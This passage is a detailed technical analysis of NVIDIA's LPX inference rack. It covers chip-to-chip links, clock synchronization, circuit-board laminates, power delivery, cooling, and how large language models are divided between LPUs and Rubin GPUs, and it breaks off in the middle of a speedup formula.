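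NVIDIA's August post describes a further time saving from sending results in small pieces. An LPU can finish 320 columns of a matrix multiplication, send off that vector and continue with the next 320. Suppose a chip takes 1 microsecond to compute ten such vectors, and the next chip needs another microsecond to process them. If the first chip sends everything at the end, the second finishes after about 2.4 microseconds. If each vector leaves as soon as it is ready, the second chip can start after less than half a microsecond and finish at about 1.5. The delay between the chips is as long as before, but both chips are working during most of it. This doesn't work for steps that need the complete list of numbers before they can start, such as rescaling a token's numbers by their average size.

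Abts and colleagues tested the approach with an *all-reduce*, an operation in which every chip contributes partial sums and receives the totals. They compared eight Groq chips with eight A100 GPUs connected by NVLink switches. The Groq system was faster for small amounts of data, although the GPUs had much more bandwidth. For large amounts, it matched the GPUs only after the researchers scaled the A100 results down to Groq's bandwidth per chip. This supports the argument about fixed delays, but the tests come from Groq, and the A100 is three GPU generations older than Rubin.

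Fast links help little when each step of a calculation needs results from the one before. The same paper includes one such calculation, Cholesky factorization, which is used to solve systems of equations. Two chips ran it 1.2 times as fast as one chip, and eight chips ran it only 1.5 times as fast as one.

It is less clear whether latency has improved since the first chip. Abts and colleagues give 722 nanoseconds per hop, about twice the 350 reported for the LP30. However, their measurements of individual links average about 217 cycles, or 241 nanoseconds at 900 MHz, which is almost exactly a third of 722. They also say the largest system, with up to five hops, stays below 3 microseconds, while five hops at 722 nanoseconds would take 3.6. The 722 nanoseconds may therefore be the total for three hops. If so, the LP30's links would have a longer latency than the first chip's, perhaps because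 faster signals need more error correction.

### Keeping the clocks together

Every LPU has its own clock, and no two run at exactly the same speed. At 1.5 GHz, two clocks that differ by ten parts per million drift apart by 15 cycles per millisecond, and an error of even one cycle would break the schedule. In its posts, NVIDIA calls the links *plesiosynchronous* (nearly synchronous) and says the hardware cancels the drift, with help from periodic synchronization in software. It gives no further details for the LP30, but in its March post it refers readers to the 2022 paper for the method used in the first chip.

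Each chip has a counter that resets to zero every 252 cycles. To measure the delay of a link, a chip sends its current count to a neighbor, which sends it straight back. The first chip then compares the returned number with its current count. In 100,000 repetitions on seven links, individual results ranged from just over 205 to just under 230 cycles, with a standard deviation of less than three cycles.

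One chip in each connected pair then acts as the reference. It regularly sends its count to the other chip, which adds the known delay and gradually adjusts its own counter to match. The pairs form a tree that covers the whole system, so all the counters follow the one at the top.

All the chips have to start a program in the same cycle. The chip at the top of the tree sends a vector to the chips below it when its counter returns to zero. Those chips check for the vector each time their own counters reach zero, and start at a preset return to zero after it arrives. In a larger system, the signal passes down the tree level by level. If the LP30 has the same counter, each level takes three counter periods because of the 350-nanosecond links, and starting a whole rack through two levels takes about 1 microsecond.

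The clocks continue to drift while the program runs, so each chip has a second, uncorrected counter. The difference between this counter and the corrected one shows how far the chip's clock has drifted since the last adjustment. At points chosen by the compiler, all chips pause for a set number of cycles, and each one lengthens or shortens its pause by that difference. This takes about one counter period, or 0.17 microseconds at the LP30's speed. The only remaining timing error comes from small variation in the links themselves.

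Groq's tests suggest that the method works across several chips. Abts and colleagues ran BERT-Large, an early language model, 24,240 times on four chips. Every run finished within 1,300 microseconds, and 99 percent finished within 1,225. Most run times were within 2 percent of the compiler's prediction, and the researchers attribute the variation to the PCIe connection with the host computer. Four chips are a much easier case than 256, though, and the researchers published no comparable test of a larger system.

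### How NVLink differs

GPUs in an NVL72 rack connect to nine trays of switches instead of directly to one another. Each GPU can therefore use all its bandwidth to communicate with any other GPU, and can change which GPU it communicates with at any moment. The switches handle this traffic as it arrives, so the delay varies with the load.

According to jianyuh's reading notes in *Nvidia Inference* (2026), each of the 144 GPUs in a rack of Rubin Ultra, the generation after Rubin, can send 14.4 terabits per second (1.8 TB/s) through 72 switch chips.

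| | LPX | Rubin Ultra with NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Path between two chips | Direct, or through one other LPU | Through a switch |
| Timing of transfers | Fixed by the compiler | Settled while the program runs |
| Bandwidth per chip, each way | 1.1 TB/s within the rack | 1.8 TB/s |
| Direct bandwidth to one other chip | 25 or 50 GB/s | Up to 1.8 TB/s |

The difference in total bandwidth is moderate, but an LPU divides its bandwidth into 30 fixed portions. This fixed split suits tensor parallelism, in which every chip sends a similar amount to all the others. It is less suitable for traffic that depends on the input, such as tokens sent to experts, because the LPU cannot move lanes from an idle link to a busy one.

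NVIDIA makes a similar distinction in its May post on networking. It recommends NVLink for prefill and for attention during decode, where large batches make bandwidth most important. It recommends C2C links for feed-forward networks at small batch sizes, where users notice small variations in delay.

### When a link or chip fails

Networks such as PCIe resend damaged messages, but an LPU can't, because the second copy would arrive after the cycle in which the program needs it. Groq's first system instead used check bits on its links, as it did in its memory, to correct simple errors without delay.

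If the check bits revealed an error that the chip could not correct, the software ran the whole inference again. If that failed too, the fault was probably permanent, and someone had to replace a cable, card or power supply. Meanwhile, a spare node could take over. A node was a box of eight chips, and Groq put nine nodes in a rack and kept one in reserve, which left 11 percent of the hardware idle. A 33-node system with a single spare left only 3 percent idle and had 256 chips available for work. Any node could replace any other because they all had the same pattern of connections.

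NVIDIA's posts on LPX do not explain what happens when an LPU or link fails. They mention no spare chips, and all 256 LPUs count toward the published totals. Because the connections are symmetrical, an operator could presumably keep one of the 16 trays in reserve, giving up 6 percent of the rack's capacity. This would be easy with a model such as Gemma 4 31B, whose weights fit on 62 LPUs. A model that fills the rack would need a spare tray in another rack, but the links between racks are too slow to replace the backplane.

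A single broken link should be less serious, since the data can go through another LPU. But that route takes longer, so the compiler would have to produce a new schedule unless the operator already had one ready.

The backplane may be harder to repair than a tray. Lockwood reports that on the earlier GB200 NVL72, inserting a tray carelessly could bend a pin in the rear cable assembly, which took the whole rack out of service for repair. LPX uses NVIDIA's MGX ETL rack design, which has a similar cable assembly, and Lockwood doubts the assembly is worth the trouble unless NVIDIA has made it much sturdier. For the later Kyber racks, NVIDIA is replacing the cables with a fixed panel and putting the fragile pins on the removable switch trays. LPX has no switch trays, so it would need a different solution.

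## Circuit boards, power supply and liquid cooling

Each tray's circuit board carries all the wires from its 16 LPUs, a total of 2,080 pairs. Of these, 960 connect the LPUs to each other, 960 go to other trays, and 160 go to other racks and the FPGAs. Patel and colleagues conclude that only an "extremely high spec" board can hold this much wiring. The board also has to deliver power to these large chips and support the cold plates that cool them.

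### What the board is made of

A multilayer board starts as sheets of copper-clad laminate. Each sheet is woven glass cloth soaked in resin, with thin copper foil on both faces. The manufacturer etches away most of the foil, leaving lines called *traces* that act as wires. It then stacks the sheets with more resin-soaked cloth between them and presses the stack under heat until it is solid. To connect traces on different layers, it drills holes through the stack and plates them with copper.

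The glass and resin insulate the copper, but they still affect its signals because a signal's electric field extends into them. The *dielectric constant* (Dk) measures how much the insulation slows a signal, which travels at the speed of light divided by √Dk. The *dissipation factor* (Df) measures how much of the signal's energy the insulation turns into heat.

Ordinary boards use E-glass, which is only a little over half silica. The rest is other oxides, which make the glass easier to melt but raise both numbers. Q-glass is almost pure silica. The glass values in this table are typical for frequencies around 10 GHz, and the laminate values come from SEMIVISION.

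| Material | Dk | Df |
|---|---|---|
| E-glass | about 6.6 | about 0.006 |
| Quartz glass | about 3.8 | about 0.0002 |
| M9 laminate with Q-glass | about 3.0 | 0.0007 |

SEMIVISION's figures, a Dk of 3.0 and a Df of 0.0007, almost certainly describe the finished laminate, though its wording could also mean the glass. Quartz has a higher Dk and a lower Df, and the resin in the laminate lowers the Dk and raises the Df.

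M9 is a trade grade of laminate made by several manufacturers. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, describes it as Q-glass (quartz) combined with HVLP4, a very smooth copper foil. The grade below, M8U, uses the same foil with a glass called Low-Dk2. By TrendForce's account, the best M8 boards already use a better glass than E-glass, so the improvement from M8 to M9 is smaller than SEMIVISION's comparison with E-glass M8 boards suggests.

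### How much of the signal the board absorbs

The LPU's 112 Gb/s lanes probably use PAM4, the usual signaling method at this speed. Each PAM4 symbol is one of four voltage levels and represents two bits, so a lane sends 56 billion symbols per second. The fastest pattern alternates between high and low, completing one cycle every two symbols, so the board has to carry frequencies up to about 28 GHz.

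The loss in the insulation, in decibels, is

dielectric loss ≈ 91 × frequency × length × √Dk × Df

with the frequency in gigahertz and the length in meters. A loss of 3 decibels halves the signal's power, and 10 decibels leave a tenth of it. The next table applies the formula to a trace of 30 cm, a plausible path across a tray. FR-4 is the ordinary board material in consumer electronics, and the middle row is an illustrative low-loss laminate.

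| Laminate | Dk | Df | Loss at 28 GHz over 30 cm | Power that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR-4 | 4.3 | 0.02 | 31.7 dB | 0.07% |
| Low-loss laminate | 3.3 | 0.002 | 2.8 dB | 53% |
| M9 with Q-glass | 3.0 | 0.0007 | 0.9 dB | 81% |

FR-4 is useless here. The difference between the low-loss laminate and M9 matters less than it seems, because the copper also absorbs energy. At 28 GHz the current flows only in the outer 0.4 micrometers or so of a trace, which raises its resistance. For a smooth trace 0.1 mm wide, a rough calculation gives a copper loss of 6 decibels over the same 30 cm. That brings the total to about 9 decibels with the low-loss laminate and 7 with M9, so about one and a half times as much signal power gets through with M9. Rough copper would increase the loss, which explains why TrendForce lists the foil together with the glass.

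Quartz also helps with timing. Each lane sends its signal as the difference between two wires, and both halves have to arrive together. In a woven cloth, one wire may run along a bundle of glass threads while the other runs over a gap filled with resin. A signal takes 1.73 nanoseconds to cover 30 cm at a Dk of 3.0. If the Dk along one wire were 2 percent higher, its half of the signal would arrive 17 picoseconds late, which is nearly the 18 picoseconds that a symbol lasts. The Dk of quartz is closer to that of the resin than E-glass's is, so this mismatch is smaller.

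A better laminate barely reduces latency. A signal would take 2.1 nanoseconds to travel the 30 cm on FR-4, 0.4 nanoseconds longer than on M9, while the whole chip-to-chip delay is about 350 nanoseconds. The laminate matters for keeping the signal intact, because an LPU cannot have damaged data resent.

### Who reported 52 layers, M9 and Q-glass

The 52-layer claim comes from SEMIVISION in February and KGI's conference report in March. Deep News reports that Ming-Chi Kuo calls LPX the first large-scale commercial use of M9 laminate and names the Chinese board maker WUS Printed Circuit as a key supplier, but he apparently doesn't give a layer count.

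SEMIVISION also wrote that NVIDIA was evaluating M9 for the *midplane*, a board that joins the trays inside a rack. That doesn't match the production rack, where copper cables connect the trays. Elsewhere the article describes a board that carries power and signals and has mounting points for cold plates, which sounds much more like the board in a tray.

The circuit boards in other AI servers have fewer layers, except for some in NVIDIA's Rubin racks. The first three rows below come from a broker's report by KGI (2025) and the next two from TrendForce.

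| Board | Layers | Laminate grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU servers | 22 | M7 to M8 |
| Amazon Trainium 2 and 2.5 | 26 | M8 |
| Meta's own AI chips | 30 to 40 | M7 to M8 |
| Rubin switch tray | 24 | M8U |
| Rubin midplane, network and CPX boards | up to 104 | M9 |
| LPX, as reported | 52 | M9 |

Kuo's claim of a "first" is doubtful if TrendForce's description of the Rubin boards still holds, because the Rubin racks are also in production. NVIDIA has dropped CPX since that description, which removes one of the M9 boards but not the midplane.

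The 52-layer count may also describe a design that NVIDIA later replaced. In February and March, NVIDIA was still planning or showing trays of eight LPUs. If those trays followed the same wiring pattern, each board had about 1,300 pairs of wires instead of 2,080.

NVIDIA's December post labels the main parts of the production tray but doesn't give the board's layer count or laminate. The claim that WUS makes the board is based on Kuo's supply-chain survey. A top-grade laminate is still quite likely, because Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the wiring alone, but there is much weaker support for a count of exactly 52 layers.

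### Drilling, yield and supply

At roughly 0.1 mm per layer, a 52-layer board would be about 5 mm thick, enough for its plated holes to interfere with signals. If a signal enters a hole at the top of the board and leaves on the fifth layer, the rest of the hole is a dead end. Part of the signal travels down it and reflects from the bottom. When the dead end is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflection cancels the signal. In M9 at 28 GHz, that length is only about 1.5 mm.

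Manufacturers usually remove the dead end by drilling it out from the other side with a slightly wider bit. In an LPX tray, however, eight of the LPUs sit on that side and need contacts there. Manufacturers could instead drill two thinner boards separately and then bond them together. Quartz makes any drilling harder because it wears down drill bits more than ordinary glass does. According to Deep News, Kuo also says quartz cloth is difficult to process in boards with many layers.

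More layers also mean more chances for a fault, and a fault in one inner layer usually ruins the whole board. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of being good, 77 percent of 26-layer boards would work, but only 59 percent of 52-layer boards. *Advanced Packaging & Substrates*, an unsigned market overview, reports similar yields of about 73 percent for boards with 24–28 layers and 62 percent for boards with more than 40. Its figures seem to come from a Goldman Sachs estimate. At a 62 percent yield, a manufacturer has to start 161 boards to get 100 good ones, compared with 137 at 73 percent, and each of the 161 uses more laminate.

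In March, Kuo forecast that NVIDIA would ship 300 to 500 LPX racks in 2026 and 15,000 to 20,000 in 2027. With 16 trays per rack, board production would have to rise from at most 8,000 in 2026 to at least 240,000 in 2027. The forecast may be too high, but even a quarter of that increase would be steep for a board this difficult to make.

The supply of specialty glass may be a tighter limit than the capacity of the board factories. Japanese suppliers have a near-monopoly on this glass, according to leonliao, an essayist on Chinese industry, though Chinese companies are moving into low-loss glass and smooth copper foil. *AI Server PCB*, an unsigned primer, attributes 80 percent of the industry's pricing power to the glass-cloth makers. That figure seems to be an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with leonliao's account of where the shortage lies. LPX avoids the shortages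 of HBM and advanced packaging, but if the M9 reports are right, it depends on another scarce material.

### How much power the rack draws

NVIDIA gave no power figure for the LP30 at launch. morethanmoore reported one analyst's estimate of 600 watts per chip but could not confirm it. KGI's figure of 11.1 kilowatts per tray makes the estimate more credible. Sixteen chips at 600 watts each would use 9.6 kilowatts, leaving 1.5 kilowatts for the CPU, the FPGAs, the network processor and conversion losses. Eight chips would leave 6.3 kilowatts for the same parts, which is far too much.

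KGI was therefore probably describing the 16-LPU tray, even though NVIDIA was showing eight-LPU trays at the time. A rack with 16 of the larger trays would draw about 178 kilowatts, half the 355 kilowatts that the March layout would imply.

A one-page note from Groq (2024) allows a second check. Groq put the energy needed to fetch data at 0.3 picojoules per bit from on-chip SRAM and about 6 from HBM. Reading SRAM at the LP30's full 150 TB/s would then take 360 watts, which is compatible with a 600-watt chip. Reading HBM at that rate would take 7,200 watts. Both energy figures date from before the LP30 and the Rubin GPU, so the current values are probably lower.

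Groq presents this as a 20-fold energy saving, but the saving is per byte read, and a GPU can use one read for many requests. With 20 requests in a batch, a GPU would use as much energy per token to fetch weights as an LPU serving one request.

### Requesting current before the chip needs it

Chips made on a process like the LP30's run at roughly 0.75 volts. At that voltage, a 600-watt chip would draw 800 amperes, and the 16 chips in a tray would draw nearly 13,000. Regulators close to the chips convert a higher voltage down to this level so that these large currents travel only a short distance.

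When the matrix units start after a pause, the demand for current jumps within a few nanoseconds, but a regulator may take a microsecond or so to respond. Capacitors on the board and in the chip supply the difference, but the voltage sags until the regulator catches up. Engineers call this *droop*. When the load stops suddenly, the voltage overshoots.

Voltage droop makes transistors switch more slowly, so a result may not be ready when the next clock cycle begins. Some processors respond by briefly slowing their clock, but an LPU can't easily do this without losing synchronization with the other chips. The usual alternative is to always run the chip at a higher voltage than it needs, which wastes power.

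The compiler can calculate upcoming demand for current from its schedule. A regulator that takes a microsecond to respond must receive its request 1,500 cycles ahead. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, LPX sends its regulators these requests in advance. NVIDIA reported that this and other smoothing cut voltage droop by 60 percent and also reduced overshoot.

The benefit depends on the size of the original droop, and ServeTheHome gives the percentage but not the voltages. If a chip needs at least 0.70 volts and its supply droops by 0.05 volts, the regulator has to provide 0.75 volts. Cutting the droop by 60 percent would lower that to 0.72 volts. The power used for switching transistors grows with the square of the voltage, so it would fall by about 8 percent. Across 256 chips at 600 watts each, that would save around 12 kilowatts. An operator could instead keep the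 voltage the same and use the extra margin for reliability.

Fixed timing causes a power problem because synchronized chips can all change their demand in the same cycle. If every LPU went from 300 to 600 watts at once, the rack's demand would jump by 77 kilowatts. When GPUs run independently, some of these jumps even out by chance. On LPX, the compiler has to even them out, for example by starting groups of chips at slightly different times. A slide titled "Rack-Scale Smoothing" in the talk suggests that NVIDIA smooths demand across the whole rack, although ServeTheHome doesn't describe the method.

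The compiler can't predict when users will send requests, or therefore when the rack will go from idle to busy. Power demand also depends on the data. A circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change, so the same multiplication takes more power with some numbers than with others. The schedule therefore predicts the pattern of power demand better than its exact level.

NVIDIA published a separate post on power on 15 September 2026. Its title credits deterministic execution with "power-efficient high-interactivity inference". In the opening shown on its developer site, NVIDIA calls power "a defining constraint" for large AI data centers. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity has to plan for peak demand, so a rack with steadier demand leaves more of the supply for computing.

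### From the chip to the coolant

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. At 600 watts, an LP30 with a die of around 800 mm² would give off about 75 watts per square centimeter. The heat passes from the silicon through a thin layer of conductive material into a metal *cold plate*. Coolant flows through narrow channels inside the plate and carries the heat out of the rack, usually to a heat exchanger that transfers it to the building's water. SEMIVISION expected LPX to use cold plates similar to the microchannel plates in the Vera Rubin NVL72.

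The temperature of the chip follows from

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

where the thermal resistance is the number of degrees the path adds per watt. With coolant at 45 °C, 600 watts and an illustrative resistance of 0.05 °C per watt, the chip would reach 75 °C. Lowering the resistance to 0.04 would make the chip 6 degrees cooler, or allow coolant that is 6 degrees warmer. Warmer coolant is an advantage because outside air can often cool it without refrigeration.

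Air would be a poor substitute for liquid cooling. Removing 11.1 kilowatts from a tray with air that warms by 20 degrees would require about 460 liters of air per second to pass through an opening 9 cm high. Water warming by the same amount would require a flow of only about 0.13 liters per second. The chips on the underside of the board make air cooling even harder because they also need a clear path for airflow. In a liquid-cooled tray, they can have their own cold plates.

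NVIDIA did not have to develop the rack's cooling and power supply from scratch. According to CRN, it started work on LPX only after the licensing deal and used MGX, its modular rack design, to build it quickly. StorageReview adds that NVIDIA seems to have developed LPX from the planned CPX rack, which would have saved more time. The Vera Rubin NVL72 also uses MGX, so a data center can largely plan the same power and coolant connections for both racks.

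Liquid cooling also reduces the electricity that a building uses for fans and refrigeration. This overhead is usually measured by *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. In a March post on performance per watt, NVIDIA gives a PUE of about 1.25 for its Blackwell systems, which still cool about a fifth of their capacity with air, and 1.1 for the fully liquid-cooled Vera Rubin. A 178-kilowatt rack would account for about 222 kilowatts of the building's power at a PUE of 1.25 and about 196 at 1.1. The saving depends on the building and the climate, and NVIDIA's figures are for the whole platform, not for LPX alone.

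Part of a chip can be too hot even when the chip's average temperature is acceptable. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot, but on an LPU this would disrupt the schedule. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA's software instead accounts for heat when it assigns work, and spreads the work over the chip to avoid hot spots.

The compiler has some freedom to do this. If the LP30 resembles Groq's first chip, the compiler can choose among four multiplier arrays and 88 memory slices. Hot spots build up over milliseconds, and Gemma 4 31B produced a token every 0.29 milliseconds in the benchmark, so temperature depends on the average activity over several tokens. Each token repeats much the same program, so the compiler can calculate that average before the program runs. But moving work away from a hot area can lengthen the data's path, so a cooler layout may take a few more cycles.

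## How a model is divided between LPUs and GPUs

An LPX rack has 128 GB of SRAM, and the largest language models need many times that for their weights alone. A model's size therefore largely determines which part of the work an operator can give to the LPUs.

### How many LPUs a model needs

Dividing the size of the weights by the 500 MB on each chip gives the minimum number of LPUs.

| Parameters | At one byte each | At half a byte each |
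|---|---|---|
| 31 billion | 62 LPUs (a quarter of a rack) | 31 LPUs |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 LPUs (8 racks) | 1,000 LPUs (4 racks) |
| 2 trillion | 4,000 LPUs (16 racks) | 2,000 LPUs (8 racks) |

NVIDIA's December post gives the exact SRAM size as 480 MiB, or 503 million bytes, which lowers these counts by less than 1 percent.

Press reports say a model needs about a thousand LPUs per trillion parameters. That is correct at half a byte per parameter, but the LP30's smallest format, FP8, uses one byte, so a trillion parameters need about two thousand LP30s. The planned LP35 would come closer to the press figure, at about 1,125 chips, because its NVFP4 format uses half a byte per parameter plus scaling factors.

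SRAM can store bits in any format, so a program could keep four-bit weights in memory and expand them to FP8 just before use. This would probably be slow. On Groq's first chip, the vector unit could do 5,120 operations per clock cycle, and the streams could carry 20,480 one-byte weights to the multipliers in the same time. Even at one operation per weight, the expansion would cut the supply of weights to a quarter. NVIDIA has not described such a scheme for the LP30. Rubin GPUs can use NVFP4 directly, so the same trillion-parameter model could take up 563 GB on GPUs and 1,000 GB on LPUs.

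If the LPUs also handle attention, they need room for the KV cache. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) gives the cache's size as 96 kilobytes per token for Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B, at one byte per number. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two other large Chinese models, use a compressed cache of about 35 kilobytes per token. NVIDIA's example of a premium service has contexts of 400,000 tokens. At that length, one user's cache would fill 77 LPUs with Qwen3-235B and 28 with DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. Ten users would need more than a whole rack with any of these models, before counting the weights.

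When NVIDIA announced the rack, morethanmoore doubted that 128 GB was enough for trillion-parameter models and suggested using the rack for 70-billion-parameter coding models instead. Even models of that size leave little memory for long texts. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B would leave 58 GB free. Each user with 128,000 tokens of text would need a 21.5 GB cache, so the rack would have room for two such users.

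### What the DDR5 can hold

The rack's 12 TB of DDR5 could hold six copies of a two-trillion-parameter model, but the single lane from each LPU to its FPGA is too slow to run the model from that memory. The 256 lanes carry a total of 3.2 TB/s, a sixth of the memory bandwidth of one Rubin GPU. The lanes are probably the bottleneck, because the eight on each FPGA carry a total of 100 GB/s, while jianyuh roughly estimates 200 to 400 GB/s for memory of this kind.

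Copying the 14 GB cache of one user with 400,000 tokens of text from DDR5 to SRAM takes at least 4.4 milliseconds. The user would not notice this delay if it happened only once, at the start of a reply. But if the LPUs had to read the cache from DDR5 for every token, they could generate at most about 230 tokens per second.

The DDR5 is therefore useful for storing the caches of conversations that are waiting, for example while an AI agent runs a program or a person types. The roughly 8 TB attached to the FPGAs could hold nearly 600 caches of this size. It could also keep other models' weights ready to load. Patel and colleagues also suggest using it for small draft models. To run at high speed, the LPUs would still need the data for the current token in SRAM.

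### Three ways to pair LPX with GPUs

NVIDIA's August post describes three ways to combine LPX with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which differ greatly in what the two racks have to exchange. The amounts below are for DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 5,000. The last row assumes that the large model checks four drafts at a time and accepts each with a probability of 80 percent.

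| GPUs do | LPUs do | What crosses the network | Amount | Exchanges per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | All of decode | KV cache | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| Prefill and attention | Feed-forward networks | Intermediate results for each token | 6.2 GB | 290,000 |
| Prefill, and checking drafts | Drafting | Draft tokens and corrections | Tens of kilobytes | About 1,500 |

### GPUs process the prompt and LPUs write the answer

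In the simplest arrangement, *prefill-decode disaggregation*, the GPUs process the prompt and build its KV cache. They send the cache to LPX, which holds it in SRAM with the model's weights and generates the whole answer. The rack's 32 Ethernet links of 400 Gb/s can carry 1.6 TB per second, so the 3.5 GB in the example would take about 2 milliseconds to send at full speed.

In a longer session, the GPUs also have to process each new message or file. To do this, they need the keys and values for any text the LPUs have generated since the last input. LPX could send these back, or the GPUs could recompute them from the text. NVIDIA doesn't say which method it uses.

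The two racks depend little on each other. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) notes that an operator can expand the prefill and decode systems separately and connect them as needed. A slow GPU delays the start of the answer but doesn't slow the rest of it.

The drawback is that the LPUs must hold the entire model and every active cache. Gemma 4 31B leaves 97 GB of a rack free for caches. A trillion-parameter model would need eight racks for its weights and more for its users' caches.

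### One token's path when GPUs do the attention

*Attention-FFN disaggregation* (AFD) keeps the KV cache in the GPUs' HBM, so the LPUs need to hold only the feed-forward weights. Longer texts and additional users therefore no longer take up SRAM. AFD hardly reduces the number of weights in SRAM for a large mixture of experts, because nearly all of the model's weights are in its feed-forward networks. The Cryptonomist (2026) gives a figure of 98.9 percent for Kimi K2, apparently referring to this share.

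Patel and colleagues trace AFD to MegaScale-Infer and Step-3, 2025 systems from the Chinese companies ByteDance and StepFun. The original aim was to get more total output from expensive hardware. GPUs that hold no experts have room for more users' caches. The machines that hold the experts collect tokens from many attention GPUs, so they can use each weight for more tokens. According to *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MegaScale-Infer reported up to 1.9 times the output per GPU. Hadidi reports that ByteDance uses AFD on nearly 10,000 GPUs. NVIDIA uses it mainly to generate each user's tokens faster.

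DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, and most of its layers have 256 experts plus one that every token uses. With AFD, a token passes through such a layer as follows.

1. A Rubin GPU computes the token's query, key and value, and adds the key and value to the cache in HBM.
2. The GPU reads the cache for the whole conversation and computes attention.
3. The gating network picks eight experts for the token.
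4. The GPU sends the token's numbers to the LPUs that hold those experts. This step is called *dispatch*. The numbers travel over Ethernet and through an FPGA.
5. Each expert multiplies the numbers by its weights, applies its activation function and multiplies again.
6. The system adds up the experts' results in the proportions set by the gating network and returns the total to the GPU. This is the *combine* step.
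7. The GPU adds the total to the token's existing numbers and begins the next layer.

The sources disagree about where the gating network runs. Fu and colleagues put it on the GPUs in their own system, while The Cryptonomist assigns it to LPX. NVIDIA's posts don't settle the question.

If the numbers use one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, as in Fu and colleagues' system, one round trip moves 21.5 kilobytes. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, so every output token makes 58 round trips, or 116 crossings of the network. Even the larger return transfer, 14 kilobytes, takes only 0.3 microseconds on a single Ethernet link, so the fixed delay of each crossing matters much more than the amount of data.

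Some newer models should need fewer round trips between LPUs and GPUs. In its August post, NVIDIA describes an exchange "once per full-attention layer", which suggests that LPUs can run other kinds of layer on their own. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, only 15 of 60 layers use full attention. The others keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, which could stay in SRAM. Such a model might need only 15 round trips per token.

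### Whether the trip is worth its delay

NVIDIA claims on its product page that the connection reduces latency "to near zero", but gives no figure. Hadidi estimates 4 microseconds per crossing for an ordinary network between racks, so the 116 crossings would take 0.46 milliseconds per token. NVIDIA's target for its premium example is 400 tokens per second, or 2.5 milliseconds per token, and the network would use almost a fifth of that time.

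The time saved by putting the experts on LPUs depends on how long GPUs would take to read them. With 100 requests in a batch, nearly all 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer receive at least one token, so the system has to read about 11.3 GB. At full bandwidth, this takes 72 Rubin GPUs 8.2 microseconds and an LPX rack 0.3 microseconds. The LPX rack therefore saves about 8 microseconds per layer, which is about as long as two crossings between GPUs and LPUs take at 4 microseconds each.

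GPUs that share the experts also have to send tokens to one another, and Hadidi assumes each trip over links like NVLink takes 0.5 to 2 microseconds. With this included, AFD is faster if a crossing to LPX takes less than about 5 microseconds. For a two-trillion-parameter model with 60 layers, the GPUs would need 24 microseconds to read each layer, and the break-even point rises to about 13 microseconds. The actual figures will differ, because GPUs don't reach full bandwidth in such short reads and also have delays between kernels. But the calculation supports NVIDIA's emphasis on very large models.

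A batch of this size also suits the LPUs, because each expert receives about three tokens on average, close to the four at which an LPU's arithmetic speed and SRAM bandwidth are balanced.

AFD cannot shorten attention itself. If attention takes 60 percent of a decode step, even an infinitely fast feed-forward network would make the step only 1.7 times as fast. Hadidi modeled eight cases in which only the feed-forward networks moved to a faster type of chip. The time saved in those networks equaled 17 to 39 percent of the original time per token, but the total time per token fell in only three cases. In one of the others, it did not change because attention was still the bottleneck, and in another it rose by 35 percent because of the added communication delay.

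### Keeping both racks busy

With a single batch of requests, the GPUs would be idle while the LPUs ran the experts, and the LPUs would be idle while the GPUs computed attention. The usual remedy, *ping-pong* scheduling, divides the requests into smaller groups called micro-batches. While the LPUs run the experts for one group, the GPUs compute attention for another, and then the groups swap. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips confirms that NVIDIA overlaps GPU and LPU work in this way.

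For layers that all take the same time, Hadidi gives a formula that amounts to

time per layer = the larger of (M × the longest stage) and (the sum of all four stages)

where M is the number of micro-batches, and the stages are attention, dispatch, experts and combine, each timed for one micro-batch. Suppose attention takes 20 microseconds, the experts take 10 and each network trip takes 5. One micro-batch needs 40 microseconds per layer, and the GPUs are idle for half of it. With two, the layer still takes 40 microseconds, but the GPUs are busy throughout and the system produces twice as many tokens.

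If the experts also took 20 microseconds, the round trip would last 50. Two micro-batches would then leave each rack idle for 10 microseconds per layer. A third would fill that gap and raise total output by a quarter, but each micro-batch would then take 60 microseconds per layer. Micro-batches therefore keep the racks busy during network transfers but don't shorten the user's wait, because a token can't get through a layer in less time than the four stages take together.

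Fu and colleagues tested one to four micro-batches on a GPU rack and found that two worked best. Each additional micro-batch makes the GPUs read the attention weights again and splits the work into smaller multiplications, which run less efficiently.

This kind of schedule is sensitive to delays. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* calls the version with three micro-batches "fragile", because a delay in either attention or the experts quickly holds up the other. The LPUs' fixed schedule removes one source of timing variation, but it can't prevent delays on the Ethernet network or stop many tokens from being routed to the same expert.

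The two sides also need to be the right size for each other. Longer texts make attention slower but leave the work per token in the experts unchanged. In Fu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-235B, the best ratio rose from five attention machines per expert machine at about 4,000 tokens to eleven at about 16,000. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) derives a single statistic that an operator can estimate from records of past requests and use to choose this ratio. With LPX, the size of the model sets the minimum number of LPUs, so the operator mainly adjusts the number of GPUs.

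### What studies of AFD have found

Most published studies of AFD use the same kind of chip on both sides, which tests whether separating attention from the experts helps in itself. The results depend heavily on what AFD is compared with.

Fu and colleagues built an AFD system for the GB200 NVL72, the GPU rack two generations before Vera Rubin, and tested it with three mixture-of-experts models. The system produced 1.30 to 2.36 times as many tokens per GPU as a conventional setup that spread the experts over only four GPUs. The ratio fell to between 0.99 and 1.17 when the conventional setup could use up to 64 GPUs, with the best number chosen for each test.

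Their explanation is that spreading the experts widely already frees most of the memory that AFD is supposed to free. They express the speedup as

speedup = batch gain × overlap gain × r ÷ (r + 1)

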